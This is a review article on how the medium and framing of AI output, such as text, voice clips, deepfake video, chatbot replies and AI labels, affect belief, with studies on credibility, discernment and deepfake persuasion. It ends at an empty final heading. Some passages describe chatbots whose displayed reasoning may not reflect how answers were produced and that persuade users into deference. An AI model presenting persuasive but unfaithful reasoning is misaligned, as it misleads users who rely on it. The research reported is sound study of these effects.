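# How the Medium and Framing of AI Output Affect Whether People Believe It

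## What it means to trust a claim, and how experiments measure it

People encounter AI output in many forms, such as a chatbot's typed answer, a voice assistant's spoken one, a news article drafted by a language model, or a video of a politician speaking words that software generated. Psychologists, communication researchers and computer scientists have run experiments to test whether the form of a claim affects how readily people believe it and whether they act on it. Their results are hard to compare, partly because researchers use "trust" to mean several different things.

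An invented example is the false claim that gargling vinegar cures strep throat within two days, so there is no need for antibiotics. The same words could reach people as an article on a health site, under a headline and a reporter's name, as a chatbot's reply to a typed question, as a forum post by a user called nurse_kay, or as a ten-second clip made with voice-cloning software to sound like a well-known doctor who never said them.

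Modality is the medium of a claim, which can be text, still image, audio or video. The article, the chatbot reply and the forum post are all text, and the doctor clip is audio. Framing is everything around a claim that indicates how to take it, such as its format, its named source, or a label or warning. The article and the chatbot reply differ only in framing. Attribution is the part of framing that states who or what made the claim, such as the reporter's name, nurse_kay, or a line reading "generated by AI". The last of these is an AI label, which identifies only the claim's origin and can appear on true or false claims. The chatbot reply has a conversational format, meaning the information comes as a typed or spoken reply in a dialogue instead of as a fixed page. The doctor clip is a deepfake, which is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that shows someone saying or doing something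 they did not.

### Five things that studies call trust

One way to measure trust in a recording is to ask people whether they believe the event in it took place. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) showed Americans short clips or transcripts of them. After a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders, they asked how strongly respondents believed that Sanders "actually said that tuition to public colleges and universities should be free".

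They also asked whether respondents agreed that tuition should be free. Comparing the answers across groups measures persuasion, which is a change in attitude or belief caused by a message. In MIT News' *Is watching believing?*, David Rand, one of the researchers, used advertisements for stain remover to explain the difference between believing an event happened and being persuaded. A viewer can wonder whether the stain really came out on camera, and separately decide how much they want to buy the product. In these experiments, video raised belief in the event more than it raised agreement.

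Perceived credibility is how accurate, believable and trustworthy people rate a message. Appelman and Sundar (2016), in *Measuring message credibility*, built a scale from the adjectives "accurate," "authentic" and "believable." Other researchers replace one of the adjectives or ask a single question. *Believing in Credibility Measures* (2023), a review of quantitative studies published between 1951 and 2018, found no consensus on what credibility is or how to measure it. A half-point rise in one experiment may therefore not be equivalent to a half-point rise in another.

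General trust in a source is the attitude people hold towards, say, ChatGPT or Wikipedia as a whole. People can trust one source more in general but find particular passages more credible when they come from another. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) asked about both in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. Their participants named online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy source, but rated particular passages as more credible when a chatbot or voice assistant delivered them.

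People rely on a claim when they act on it or adopt it as their answer, regardless of how much they say they trust it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. They divide failures of reliance into over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

Suppose Ana hears the voice clip. She is sure the doctor said it, and she has admired this doctor for years. The claim sounds too easy to her, so she rates its credibility two out of five, and she still thinks strep throat needs antibiotics. But it is Saturday night, the clinic is closed and she has vinegar in the cupboard, so she puts off treatment and gargles with it. She scores high on event belief, source trust and reliance, and low on credibility and persuasion. Her brother thinks the clip is fake, but it still persuades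 him slightly, leaving him less sure that strep throat needs antibiotics.

Real participants' trust and behavior also diverge. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed graduate students who trusted teaching assistants but were too embarrassed to ask them questions, and who distrusted AI but used it constantly. One explained that nobody else was available at two in the morning. The evidence is eight students' descriptions of their own habits, so it shows that the pattern exists but little about how common it is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow an AI's recommendations. Squaring that gives 0.181, so differences in reported trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much people followed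 the recommendations.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), undergraduates answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI advisor, learning the correct answer after each conversation. For one group, the advisor was wrong in the first four conversations. On the fifth question it argued against the participant's own answer, and 61% switched to its side. But when asked at the end how likely they would be to follow the advisor's advice in a real situation, this group rated it 2.5 out of 7.

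The 61% has to be compared with a baseline, because the researchers had picked a fifth question on which each participant felt unsure, and unsure people change their minds anyway. They set the baseline chance of switching at (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's initial confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. This chance ranges from zero for someone certain (c = 1) to one half for someone with no idea (c = 0), and it averaged 40%. The advisor therefore raised the rate of switching by about 20 percentage points, which is still a lot for an advisor that had given no correct answers.

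### Discernment

The most important measure is discernment, the gap between the credibility people give to true claims and to false ones. An average credibility rating can hide this gap. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, calculate it as the mean rating of true items minus the mean rating of false items. Here are invented ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for true and false health claims in three formats.

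| Format | True claims | False claims | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Voice clip | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot answer | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

Compared with the article, the voice clip raises the rating of every claim by half a point, while the chatbot answer raises only the ratings of false claims, also by half a point. The two formats would look equally harmful in a study that tested only false claims. If the study averaged over all the claims, the voice clip would look more worrying, because it raises the mean rating by 0.5 and the chatbot answer raises it by 0.25.

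The chatbot format is worse than the voice clip. Listeners to the voice clip rate every claim half a point higher, but they still separate true from false as well as before, so someone who knew about the effect could subtract half a point from every rating. That correction doesn't work for the chatbot, because it raises belief only in false claims, and marking every answer down would make people underrate the true ones. The voice clip also leads people to accept more good advice, a benefit the chatbot lacks. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, found the same pattern as in the chatbot example, with a change of format raising ratings of false health texts and making no detectable difference to true ones.

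An equal rise in belief in true and false claims can still do harm. Guay and colleagues point out that subtracting belief in false claims from belief in true ones assumes that believing one false claim does as much harm as believing one true claim does good. That assumption fails if the false claim keeps somebody from taking antibiotics and the true one is about storing onions. Guay and colleagues therefore advise researchers to state in advance how they will weight the two kinds of belief, and to report the true and false ratings separately as well as the gap. Similarly, a warning that reduces belief in all claims by the same amount leaves discernment unchanged, even though people believe false claims less.

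### How an experiment isolates the medium

People who ask chatbots about a sore throat differ from people who read articles about it. They may be younger, more worried or more trusting to begin with, so comparing the two groups would confuse the effect of the format with differences between the audiences. Randomly assigning participants to a format avoids this by making the groups alike on average in everything else. Chatbots and journalists also write differently, which experiments can control for by using the same words in both formats.

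Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero randomly assigned participants to see health texts as screenshots of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Everyone read four texts, two true and two false, and rated each from 1 to 5; 405 people remained in the analysis. Anderl and colleagues wrote an accurate and a faulty version of every text, so that half the participants saw a given topic with errors and half without. Otherwise, a false claim might score low only because its subject is strange. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero's four topics, for example, included urine therapy and vitamin C, which differ in more than whether the claims about them were true.

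Two formats can carry the same words and still differ in other ways. In the Polish materials, the article had a photograph, and the forum post had voting buttons and a username that suggested medical expertise. Any difference in ratings therefore reflects the format as a whole, and researchers need further conditions to find out which feature caused it. Anderl and colleagues ran one such check in their second experiment, where some participants saw the same formats without the ChatGPT, Alexa or Wikipedia branding. Video is harder to compare with text because pictures carry information that the spoken words lack. Wittenberg and colleagues therefore added descriptions of the key visuals to their transcripts, although nobody would normally read a text like that.

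A control group receives no message. Without one, a researcher can learn that the clip persuaded more people than the article did, but not how much either changed people's beliefs. Suppose 34% of those who heard the vinegar clip think antibiotics are unnecessary, against 30% of those who read the article. If 29% of the control group think so too, the article had almost no effect. If only 10% do, both formats misled many people and the choice between them hardly matters. A control group helps with only some of the five measures. Wittenberg and colleagues could ask everyone about tuition fees, but they could not ask people who had seen no clip whether its events were real.

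Preregistration means that researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses before they analyse the data. It stops them from trying twenty comparisons and reporting only the one that worked, and it makes failed predictions visible. Jones and colleagues predicted that their AI advisor would persuade more people when it argued for the truth. In their first experiment it succeeded 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, a difference too small to be evidence of an effect in either direction, and they reported that their prediction had failed. The plan should also say which participants will be excluded. Anderl and colleagues followed their plan when they excluded 44 of their 600 participants for looking up the answers online.

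Preregistration does not guarantee a good design. Jones and colleagues describe one of their own preregistered comparisons as poorly designed, because it compared conversations in which the advisor was right half the time with earlier ones in which it was mostly right. Exclusions can also weaken random assignment, even when everyone follows the rules. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero removed 49 people who misremembered which format they had seen. This was sensible, but those people had already read the texts, and if one format was easier to forget than another, the remaining groups may no longer be quite alike.

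### Spotting a fake and believing it

Many experiments on synthetic media ask participants which items are real and which are AI-made. This measures detection, which is a poor guide to belief, because the question tells people that fakes are present and prompts them to look for odd breathing or strange hands. Ana gets no such warning when a clip turns up in a family chat. According to truth-default theory, which Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero draw on, people assume messages are honest unless something triggers suspicion, and being asked "is this fake?" is a strong trigger. A good detection score therefore shows what people can do when warned, and they may do much worse unwarned. Suspicion can also lead them to reject genuine recordings.

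Detection also concerns where content came from, which doesn't determine whether it is true. Medical advice read out by a cloned voice can be correct, for example, and a real doctor can give bad advice on camera.

People's guesses about who wrote a text affect how they rate it, even when the guesses are wrong. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed research abstracts to 69 people with experience of machine learning. Some were told who had written each abstract, and others had to guess. Those who guessed could not reliably identify the author, but their beliefs about the author were correlated with how credible they found the text. Many of them might never have thought about authorship in ordinary reading.

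Milder questions may interfere too. Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) describe a "question-behaviour effect", in which filling in a questionnaire about trust can change how much people then depend on an AI. Researchers can avoid this problem by observing what people do before asking them about trust.

### Hearsay and authoritative evidence

In everyday use, hearsay is a second-hand claim that deserves little weight until someone checks its origin. The US Federal Rules of Evidence, which Cynthia Jones reproduces in *The Hearsay Rule*, define it more narrowly as a statement that a person made outside the current trial or hearing and that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. In a lawsuit between two other people, a genuine recording of a doctor recommending vinegar is hearsay if one side offers it to prove that vinegar works, but not if that side offers it only to prove that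 the doctor said so. This distinction is close to the one between being persuaded by a claim and believing that an event happened. The rules also define the maker of a statement as a person, so courts have to decide how to classify a chatbot's output.

Authoritative evidence is a claim or record that people accept as settling a question without checking further. In everyday use it is the opposite of hearsay, but in law a record can be both. An official birth record offered to prove a date of birth is hearsay because the clerk who wrote it is not testifying, but courts can admit it under an exception for such records, and most people would regard the date as settled.

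## Three views of why people believe or doubt AI output

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether people treat AI output more like hearsay or more like authoritative evidence, and about why. One view is that people treat recordings as evidence, so they believe a cloned voice that sounds like a record of something that happened. Another is that people treat chatbots as authorities and accept their answers much as they would an expert's. A third is that people discount AI claims as hearsay unless they trust where the claims came from. Each view includes several arguments, and several of the writers below contribute to more than one view.

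### Recordings as evidence

People often judge messages by heuristics, which are quick rules such as believing whatever most other people seem to believe. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies media psychology at Pennsylvania State University, proposed in 2008 that the features of a medium prompt particular heuristics. Video and audio prompt the realism heuristic, which is to trust a message more when it resembles the world as people see and hear it. When Ana reads that a well-known doctor recommends vinegar, she knows that somebody wrote the sentence, but if she hears the recommendation in the doctor's familiar voice, with a pause for breath, it seems to come directly from the doctor, and she may never wonder who made the clip.

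This shortcut worked well while fakes were expensive. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) attributes people's general trust in video and audio partly to how much more time and money they took to fake than a sketch or a spoken statement.

Philosophers have a similar account of why recordings deserved this trust. People who rely on testimony, meaning another person's word, depend on that person to be honest and to know the subject, while perceptual evidence comes through their own senses. *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos* describes a widely held view that photographs and videos provide perceptual evidence, which has more authority than testimony. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, illustrates the difference with Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of a temple at Agrigento in Sicily. Rini had visited the temple and felt that something in the painting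 was wrong. A photograph showed that no real viewpoint gives the angle Klenze painted. Rini believed the photograph over the painting because the painting depended on Klenze's choices, much as a written description would.

Rini's main argument is that this extra authority lets recordings keep testimony honest. They act as an "epistemic backstop", catching false statements that get past other checks. Sometimes a recording exposes a particular lie. President Richard Nixon and his aides denied for months that he was involved in the Watergate cover-up. Then he handed over a 1972 tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks.

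Rini argues that recordings more often have their effect without anyone playing them, because people who know that a phone or camera may have caught an event have a reason to describe it truthfully. In 2017, President Donald Trump hinted that there were tapes of his conversations with James Comey, the FBI director he had just fired. No tapes appeared, and many observers took this as support for Comey's account. Rini reasons that Comey surely knew about Nixon's tapes and would have spoken with the possibility of new ones in mind. Rini limits the argument to public events, since few people expect anyone to record what they say at home.

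If Rini is right, the greatest harm from deepfakes may be that people stop believing genuine recordings. Rini predicts "backstop crises", in which a politician caught on tape blames software, experts argue over the recording for weeks, and the public divides by party. After several such crises, people would treat a recording as testimony, only as reliable as whoever supplied it, and the risk of being recorded would do less to deter lying. Evidence that people now doubt genuine videos would support Rini's forecast and count against the realism heuristic.

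Photoshop has existed for decades, though, and no such collapse followed. Rini replies that recordings hold people's attention more than still images do, and that software can produce fakes in large numbers and on demand. In 2016, Trump's campaign said that no camera had caught its manager grabbing a reporter's arm, and journalists then found two videos of it from different angles. The videos were convincing because hardly anyone believed that a forger could make both so quickly. Rini also points out that people already check suspicious photographs against video. This may have helped photographs keep some of their credibility, but nothing comparable is available to confirm video.

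Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, uses probability to analyse the problem in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020). Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, explains the argument with Fallis's example of venomous coral snakes and the harmless king snakes that resemble them. Where only coral snakes live, their colouring is a reliable sign of venom. It becomes less reliable if king snakes move in, even though the coral snakes are as venomous as before. Similarly, a video is evidence that an event happened, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often such videos appear when the event did not happen.

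Fallis draws on the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who measures the information a signal carries by comparing the probability of something before and after the signal arrives. For a video of an event, the formula is:

information = log₂ [P(event given the video) / P(event)]

In an invented example, Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that the doctor ever recommended vinegar. If the doctor did, there is a 50% chance that a clip of it would reach her. If the doctor did not, the chance that such a clip would reach her was 0.5% before voice cloning. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the doctor said it, given the clip, is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0045), or about 92%, and the clip carries 3.2 bits of information. If voice cloning raises the chance of a false clip to 10%, the same clip should raise her estimate only to 36% and carries 1.8 bits. If a clip were equally likely to reach her whether or not the doctor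 had said it, it would carry no information. Fallis told Axios that once deepfakes are cheap and easy to make, videos and photographs would be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing".

In this example, genuine recordings become weaker evidence along with fakes, even if nobody falls for a fake. But the calculation gives only the belief the clip would justify, and Ana may not reason this way. She might still be 92% sure when the evidence supports 36%, in which case the realism heuristic has misled her. Or, having read about voice cloning, she might stay at 10% and ignore a clip that should have made her a little more confident. Finding out which mistake people make requires experiments.

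In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, Sorell (2022) disputes Fallis's and Rini's claims and argues that deepfake technology is not particularly well suited to making political misinformation believable. If Sorell is right, a technically perfect video of an implausible event might convince few people.

On this first view, the natural safeguard is to protect the link between recordings and events. In Fallis's terms, this means making false clips rarer or helping viewers identify genuine ones, for example with detection software or a digital signature that a camera adds as it records. Rini doubts that detection will be enough. Forgers can train their software to evade the detectors, and judging by experience with fake news, corrections rarely spread as far as the original. A signature could spread with the clip if platforms keep it attached.

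### Chatbots as authorities

Ana might also have believed the vinegar claim if she had read it in a chatbot's reply. Typed text lacks the realism of a voice, so those who think people treat chatbots as authorities need a different explanation. They offer several, which don't all lead to the same predictions.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) defines the machine heuristic, one of the shortcuts Sundar named, as the habit of assuming that machines are exact and impartial, stick to rules and compute better than people do. This assumption is sensible for a calculator but less so for a chatbot, which generates answers from patterns in text and may not have checked them. Someone who uses this heuristic will probably trust an answer more after learning that a machine produced it.

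Conversation could also make an answer more believable, whether or not the speaker is a machine. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people make sense of what others say by assuming that speakers are trying to cooperate. Cooperating includes following the "maxim of quality", which is to say only what you believe to be true and have adequate evidence for. Listeners therefore presume that a reply is sincere and informed unless something suggests otherwise. Lack and colleagues suggest that AI output may be compelling because people presume the same of it. A pharmacist who says a cure takes two days has presumably learned the figure somewhere, but a language model may give a reply that looks identical only because its training made those words likely.

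In Penn State News' *Q&A*, Sundar thinks dialogue makes ChatGPT's answers seem authoritative. Each reply depends on the user's question and on what the user typed earlier, so the information seems to fit that person, which Sundar compares to having a butler. Sundar adds that users often don't realise they have received a generic answer to a specific question.

Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, add fluency and social presence, the sense of talking to someone, as reasons for trust. People tend to take smooth, grammatical, relevant writing as a sign of intelligence, even if the reasoning behind it is shallow. When a chatbot's wording seems to express empathy, they respond as they would to a person and become less critical. Gulati and Oliver also suggest that text has an advantage over video because a chat window shows no face that might look disapproving, so people feel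 safe, disclose more and trust more readily. This is nearly the opposite of the realism heuristic, by which people trust a message more when it looks and sounds more lifelike. Their suggestion is speculative, but researchers could test it by adding a face or a voice to the same chatbot.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2025) describes how people relate to chatbots using a distinction from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker. A "mere source", such as a thermometer, provides data, while an "informant" is a speaker whom people can question and hold to standards of honesty and accuracy. People treat a chatbot as an informant when they tell it that it is wrong, accept "you're right, I was mistaken" as a real correction, or get frustrated by evasive answers. Designers encourage these habits by building chatbots that apologise and use the first person.

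Petruzella applies the argument only to ordinary conversational use, and acknowledges that some researchers and developers treat the output as data to verify. The evidence is mainly how companies design chatbots, how people visibly behave with them, and readers' own experience, so it doesn't show how common the attitude is. People can also treat something as an informant without believing it, since they often doubt human informants.

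Lack and colleagues try to explain how people who talk to a chatbot come to defer to it. They focus on chain-of-thought, the intermediate text that many AI models generate before answering. Users may see this text, a summary of it, or only a status line such as "evaluating". It looks like someone working through a problem, so users come to see the system as something that could exercise judgement. Lack and colleagues argue that this impression makes deference possible but does not cause it. A person can accept that someone else is able to think and still not trust them to calculate a drug dose.

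On their account, people defer when they also believe that the system knows more than they do. The machine heuristic and years of publicity about AI matching or beating doctors strengthen that belief. The system's answer can then replace a user's own judgement of the evidence, when it should only add to it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski calls this replacement pre-emption, and it can be reasonable when the authority deserves deference. Lack and colleagues describe a study in which an AI system's explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

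Such trust could be misplaced even if the displayed steps are sensible, because they may not be how the system produced the answer. Users may also infer broad ability from a narrow success. A system that detects pneumonia well on chest scans, for example, may be poor at recognising rarer diseases. Experience corrects only some of these mistakes. People soon learn to ignore a washing machine's display if the finishing time is often wrong, but someone who asks a chatbot about an illness and then gets better may never learn whether the advice was right.

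Lack and colleagues make a theoretical case and describe the evidence from everyday use as largely anecdotal. They cite experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which experienced physicians resisted wrong AI advice better than laypeople did. This suggests that deference varies between users, and it fits their account because experts have less reason to think that the system knows more than they do.

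Supporters of this view want to change the conversation between chatbots and users. Lack and colleagues recommend limiting the reasoning that users see, especially in high-stakes settings, and teaching people that it may persuade them without explaining anything. Gulati and Oliver propose thinking of chatbots as skilled salespeople who work for the company that runs them. They want companies to disclose their commercial aims, and chatbots to show the limits of their competence, offer alternatives and prompt users to reflect. They acknowledge that openness about errors and data use could reduce users' trust, which gives companies a reason to avoid it. An AI label would add little to a chatbot, because people who open one already know what it is. If the machine heuristic is right, a label on an article could even make readers trust it more.

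### AI claims as hearsay

On the third view, learning that a claim came from AI is a reason to believe it less. Ana's brother would see the chatbot's answer about vinegar as something a machine had picked up somewhere, and would want to know the source before acting on it.

One basis for this view is algorithm aversion, a term Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced in 2015 for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it forecasts better than a human. A possible explanation is that people expect humans to have off days and learn from their errors, but see a machine's mistake as a permanent fault. The machine heuristic may make this worse, because people who expect perfection lose more trust when they see a mistake. The same person could then trust chatbots too much before first noticing an error and too little afterward. But algorithm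 aversion concerns algorithms that people have seen fail, so it may not apply to someone who has never noticed a chatbot's mistakes.

Another basis for doubt is general scepticism about online content. Harris argues that awareness of fake news, science, videos and accounts may make people reluctant to believe anything they find online. Propagandists sometimes spread contradictory stories to create this reluctance. Even people who know how to check a claim may decide that it would take too long. This kind of doubt would affect the article and the forum post as well as the chatbot's reply, so an experiment that compares formats could miss it entirely.

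Yongnam Jung, a graduate student who works with Sundar, found more specific doubts in focus groups. Participants said they used ChatGPT to look things up but were sceptical of the results because they lacked the references that Google and Wikipedia provide. They also liked having a human conversation with it, which Jung says increased their trust. The focus groups therefore offer some support for both the hearsay view and the authority view. Sundar calls the study very small and preliminary, and most participants were in higher education, where they had heard a lot about the flaws of generative AI. Many chatbots now add links to their answers, which addresses the complaint about missing references if people consider the links worth checking.

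How much people discount a chatbot's statements may also depend on the subject. Petruzella says that people accept a chatbot's statement about the date of the Battle of Hastings but dismiss its statements about its own experiences. Petruzella objects that they reject this whole category without assessing particular statements.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, extends the emphasis on origins to recordings. Rini contrasts learning through one's own senses with relying on a particular person's word. Habgood-Coote replies that people often rely on a whole group who follow shared rules. The philosopher Sandy Goldberg, who is the source of this idea, applied it to instruments such as thermometers, whose readers depend on the people who designed and maintained them without knowing who those people are. Similarly, viewers of a news photograph depend on photographers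 and editors to follow rules against altering images. The philosopher Dominic Lopes argues that digital editing did not destroy trust in photography because news organisations regard manipulation as unprofessional and punish it.

Habgood-Coote supports the argument with the history of faked photographs. In the 1860s, William Mumler sold "spirit photographs", which used multiple exposures to show apparent ghosts. After Mumler's trial in 1869, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later, Eugène Appert made pictures of atrocities by pasting the heads of supporters of the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government, onto photographs of actors. In 1898, the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "Everybody 'fakes'". Press photography became more reliable after journalists built a professional identity around reporting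 facts and turned "faker" into an insult.

Habgood-Coote concludes that recordings were never as reliable as direct perception. On this view, deepfakes are further violations of rules people already broke, and they reduce the value of recordings by degrees. This is closer to Fallis's position than to Rini's forecast of a change in kind.

The history is also a problem for the hearsay view. Mumler's ghosts convinced a significant part of the public, so people do not always check where a picture came from before believing it. Habgood-Coote explains what makes it reasonable to believe a recording, which may not be what causes people to believe one. Ana heard a familiar voice in a family chat and never asked who had made the clip. Habgood-Coote's case is also partly out of date. It cited crude fakes of Volodymyr Zelensky and Vladimir Putin from 2022, and the skill and computing power needed to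 make a convincing one. AI tools have since made realistic clips much easier to produce, and rules that withstood occasional forgeries may fail when forgeries are common.

The hearsay view leads to social safeguards. Habgood-Coote suggests making "deepfake" a term of criticism, as "faker" once became, and letting communities enforce the rule against deepfakes. Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett did something similar in 2014, when they started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to expose fake Twitter accounts whose owners pretended to be Black. Habgood-Coote also proposes removing the financial incentives for deepfake pornography, banning the forums where people share it and taking down the tools, and suspects that this would be cheaper and more effective than detection software. The equivalent for written claims is to show where they came from, with an AI label, a named source or references.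 But if people already discount AI claims too heavily, a label could make them reject good advice.

### Where the views disagree

The three views differ on six questions that experiments can test. Some of the answers below are inferences, because the writers did not set out to predict experimental results.

| Question | Recordings as evidence | Chatbots as authorities | AI claims as hearsay |
|---|---|---|---|
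| Do the same words gain belief as audio or video? | Yes | They may not, since text can be enough | Only if people trust the origin |
| Does conversation add belief? | No clear prediction | Yes | No |
| Does naming AI as the source lower belief? | Yes, for recordings | No, and it may raise it | Yes |
| Do references restore belief? | Only if they confirm the event | They may add authority even when nobody opens them | Yes, if people can check them |
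| Do warnings cancel the effect? | Not fully, if realism works automatically | Not fully, since users already know it is a machine | Yes |
| Do people act as they say they will? | Not always | No, they rely on AI more than they admit | Yes |

Each view could be right about a different medium. Someone might believe videos because they look real and still doubt everything a chatbot produces. A result about deepfakes is therefore weak evidence about typed answers, and vice versa.

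Naming AI as the source also helps separate the explanations within the authority view. If people trust an answer because a machine gave it, hiding that fact should lower belief. If fluent, responsive dialogue convinces them, the same exchange should be about as convincing when they think a person is typing.

References can raise belief for different reasons. On the hearsay view, they let readers trace a claim to its origin, so a reference that doesn't support the claim should lower belief once a reader opens it. On the authority view, the mere presence of references could make an answer look well researched. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by varying whether the references support the claim and recording whether anyone opens them.

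A warning can change what people think happened without removing the impression that a video leaves. Rini describes a user of Reddit's deepfakes forum who asked for a fake sexual video of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov with another man. The user expected the video to ruin Kadyrov's reputation even though everyone would know it was fake. Nobody appears to have made the video, so the prediction went untested. If the user was right, a label that everyone reads and believes could still leave much of the harm in place.

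The last question affects how to interpret answers to all the others. Much of the support for the hearsay view comes from what people say about AI, but people who call chatbots unreliable may still follow them when tired, hurried or unsure. The participants who followed an AI advisor that had been wrong four times in a row would have seemed sceptical if judged only by their ratings.

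## Whether the same words are believed more as audio or video

If people treat recordings as evidence, they should believe a claim more when they hear or see someone make it than when they read it. Experiments support this for genuine footage, which modestly raises people's belief that an event took place. Fabricated footage is often no more convincing than a written version of the same story. For both kinds of footage, the medium usually has little effect on people's opinions.

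### Experiments in which video had an advantage

*Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) cites an early experiment that supports the realism heuristic. Interviewers around Delhi and Patna showed 180 people a WhatsApp message containing a false news story as text, audio or video. One story claimed that factories were making rice out of plastic, and another that a clothes seller was a terrorist. The third used a clip of a politician's speech, slowed down to suggest drunkenness. On a 7-point scale, people rated the credibility of the video versions at 4.58 on average, compared with 3.94 for audio and 3.87 for text.

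The gap between video and text was about 0.4 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's ratings vary that lets researchers compare results from different scales. Audio was barely more credible than text, so this experiment gives little reason to think that Ana's voice clip would convince more people than the article. Video was more credible only to people with little interest in the story's subject, while those who cared about it found the text and audio more credible. Each medium had only about 60 participants, and the makers of the original videos used ordinary editing and misleading descriptions, not AI.

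Wittenberg and colleagues ran two much larger experiments in spring 2021, with 7,609 Americans and 72 clips. Of these, 48 were political adverts and 24 were popular YouTube videos about Covid-19. For each message, chance decided whether a respondent watched the clip, read the transcript or received nothing. These were the average differences, in SDs:

| Comparison | Political adverts | Covid-19 videos |
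|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video against transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video against transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Intention to share it, video against transcript | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Agreement with the message, transcript against nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.26 SD means that the average viewer was more convinced that the event happened than about 60% of readers were. A difference of 0.08 SD means that the average viewer agreed more strongly than only about 53% of readers did. Among the 72 clips, video's largest advantage for agreement was smaller than its smallest advantage for belief. Age, party and habits of reasoning made no consistent difference.

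Video's extra persuasive effect is small, but it is about as large as the effect of the words alone. In the advert experiment, reading a transcript raised agreement by 0.07 SD over no message, and watching the clip added another 0.08. Wittenberg and colleagues estimate that up to half of a video's persuasive effect comes from something other than the information in it. They think they probably overestimated video's advantage, because an annotated transcript may be less compelling than a normal article.

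None of these clips was a deepfake, so the extra belief was mostly justified. Senator Sanders really had called for free public college, and viewers were right to be surer of it than readers were. Fact-checks are also messages people ought to believe. The Shorenstein Center (2020), a research centre at Harvard, found that they had a greater effect as voice messages in India and Pakistan, but could not tell whether this would hold elsewhere. Neither result shows that a fabrication would gain as much from audio or video.

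### Fabricated stories

For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real* (2025), Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with industry partners and a professional actor to make deepfakes, including one of an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren. In autumn 2020 they showed Americans an imitation Facebook feed of real news about the Democratic presidential candidates. Some feeds also contained the scandal as a deepfake video, a fake audio recording, a text story or a skit. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%.

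This experiment had 5,724 respondents, so it would probably have detected an advantage as large as the 0.26 SD that Wittenberg and colleagues found. An advantage of that size would have raised the deception rate from 42% to about 52%. If the six versions of the feed had equal audiences, about 950 people saw each one, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 or 5 percentage points between two of them. The deepfake video made people feel slightly more negative about Warren than the audio and text did, but that difference could have been due to chance. The video's effect on their feelings was also not detectably larger than that of an ordinary attack advert.

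*An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2025) tested fakes of Irish politicians made by an undergraduate with no special training. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that 6% of people who read a fake story said they remembered the event, compared with 14% for audio or video deepfakes and 25% for a better deepfake from a paid service. The effect on willingness to vote for a politician was less consistent. Some of the fakes about Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, made people less willing to vote for him, but fakes about the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald made no difference. Overall, Murphy and colleagues did not find deepfakes consistently more effective than simple text.

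Another large experiment contradicts the finding that the medium makes no difference. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fakes about sex, corruption and prejudice scandals on 2,085 people. The fake videos substantially harmed politicians' reputations, but the text-only fakes did not. Dan used several messages, so the result is unlikely to come from one unusual clip. Dan's fakes may have been better than Barari and colleagues', which were five years old when that paper came out. The choice of scandals or politicians could also explain why the two studies disagree.

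Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, compared text with AI-generated still images and with real video taken out of context. In December 2023 they showed 982 Americans mock news articles with the false claims that a missile had struck Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which disappeared in 2014, and that Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky had agreed to a peace deal. The three versions of the MH370 claim did not differ in credibility. For the Ukraine claim, people found the real video more credible than the text. The AI images rarely did better than text on either topic. Fact-checks lowered belief by about the same amount in every medium.

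### Why the results differ

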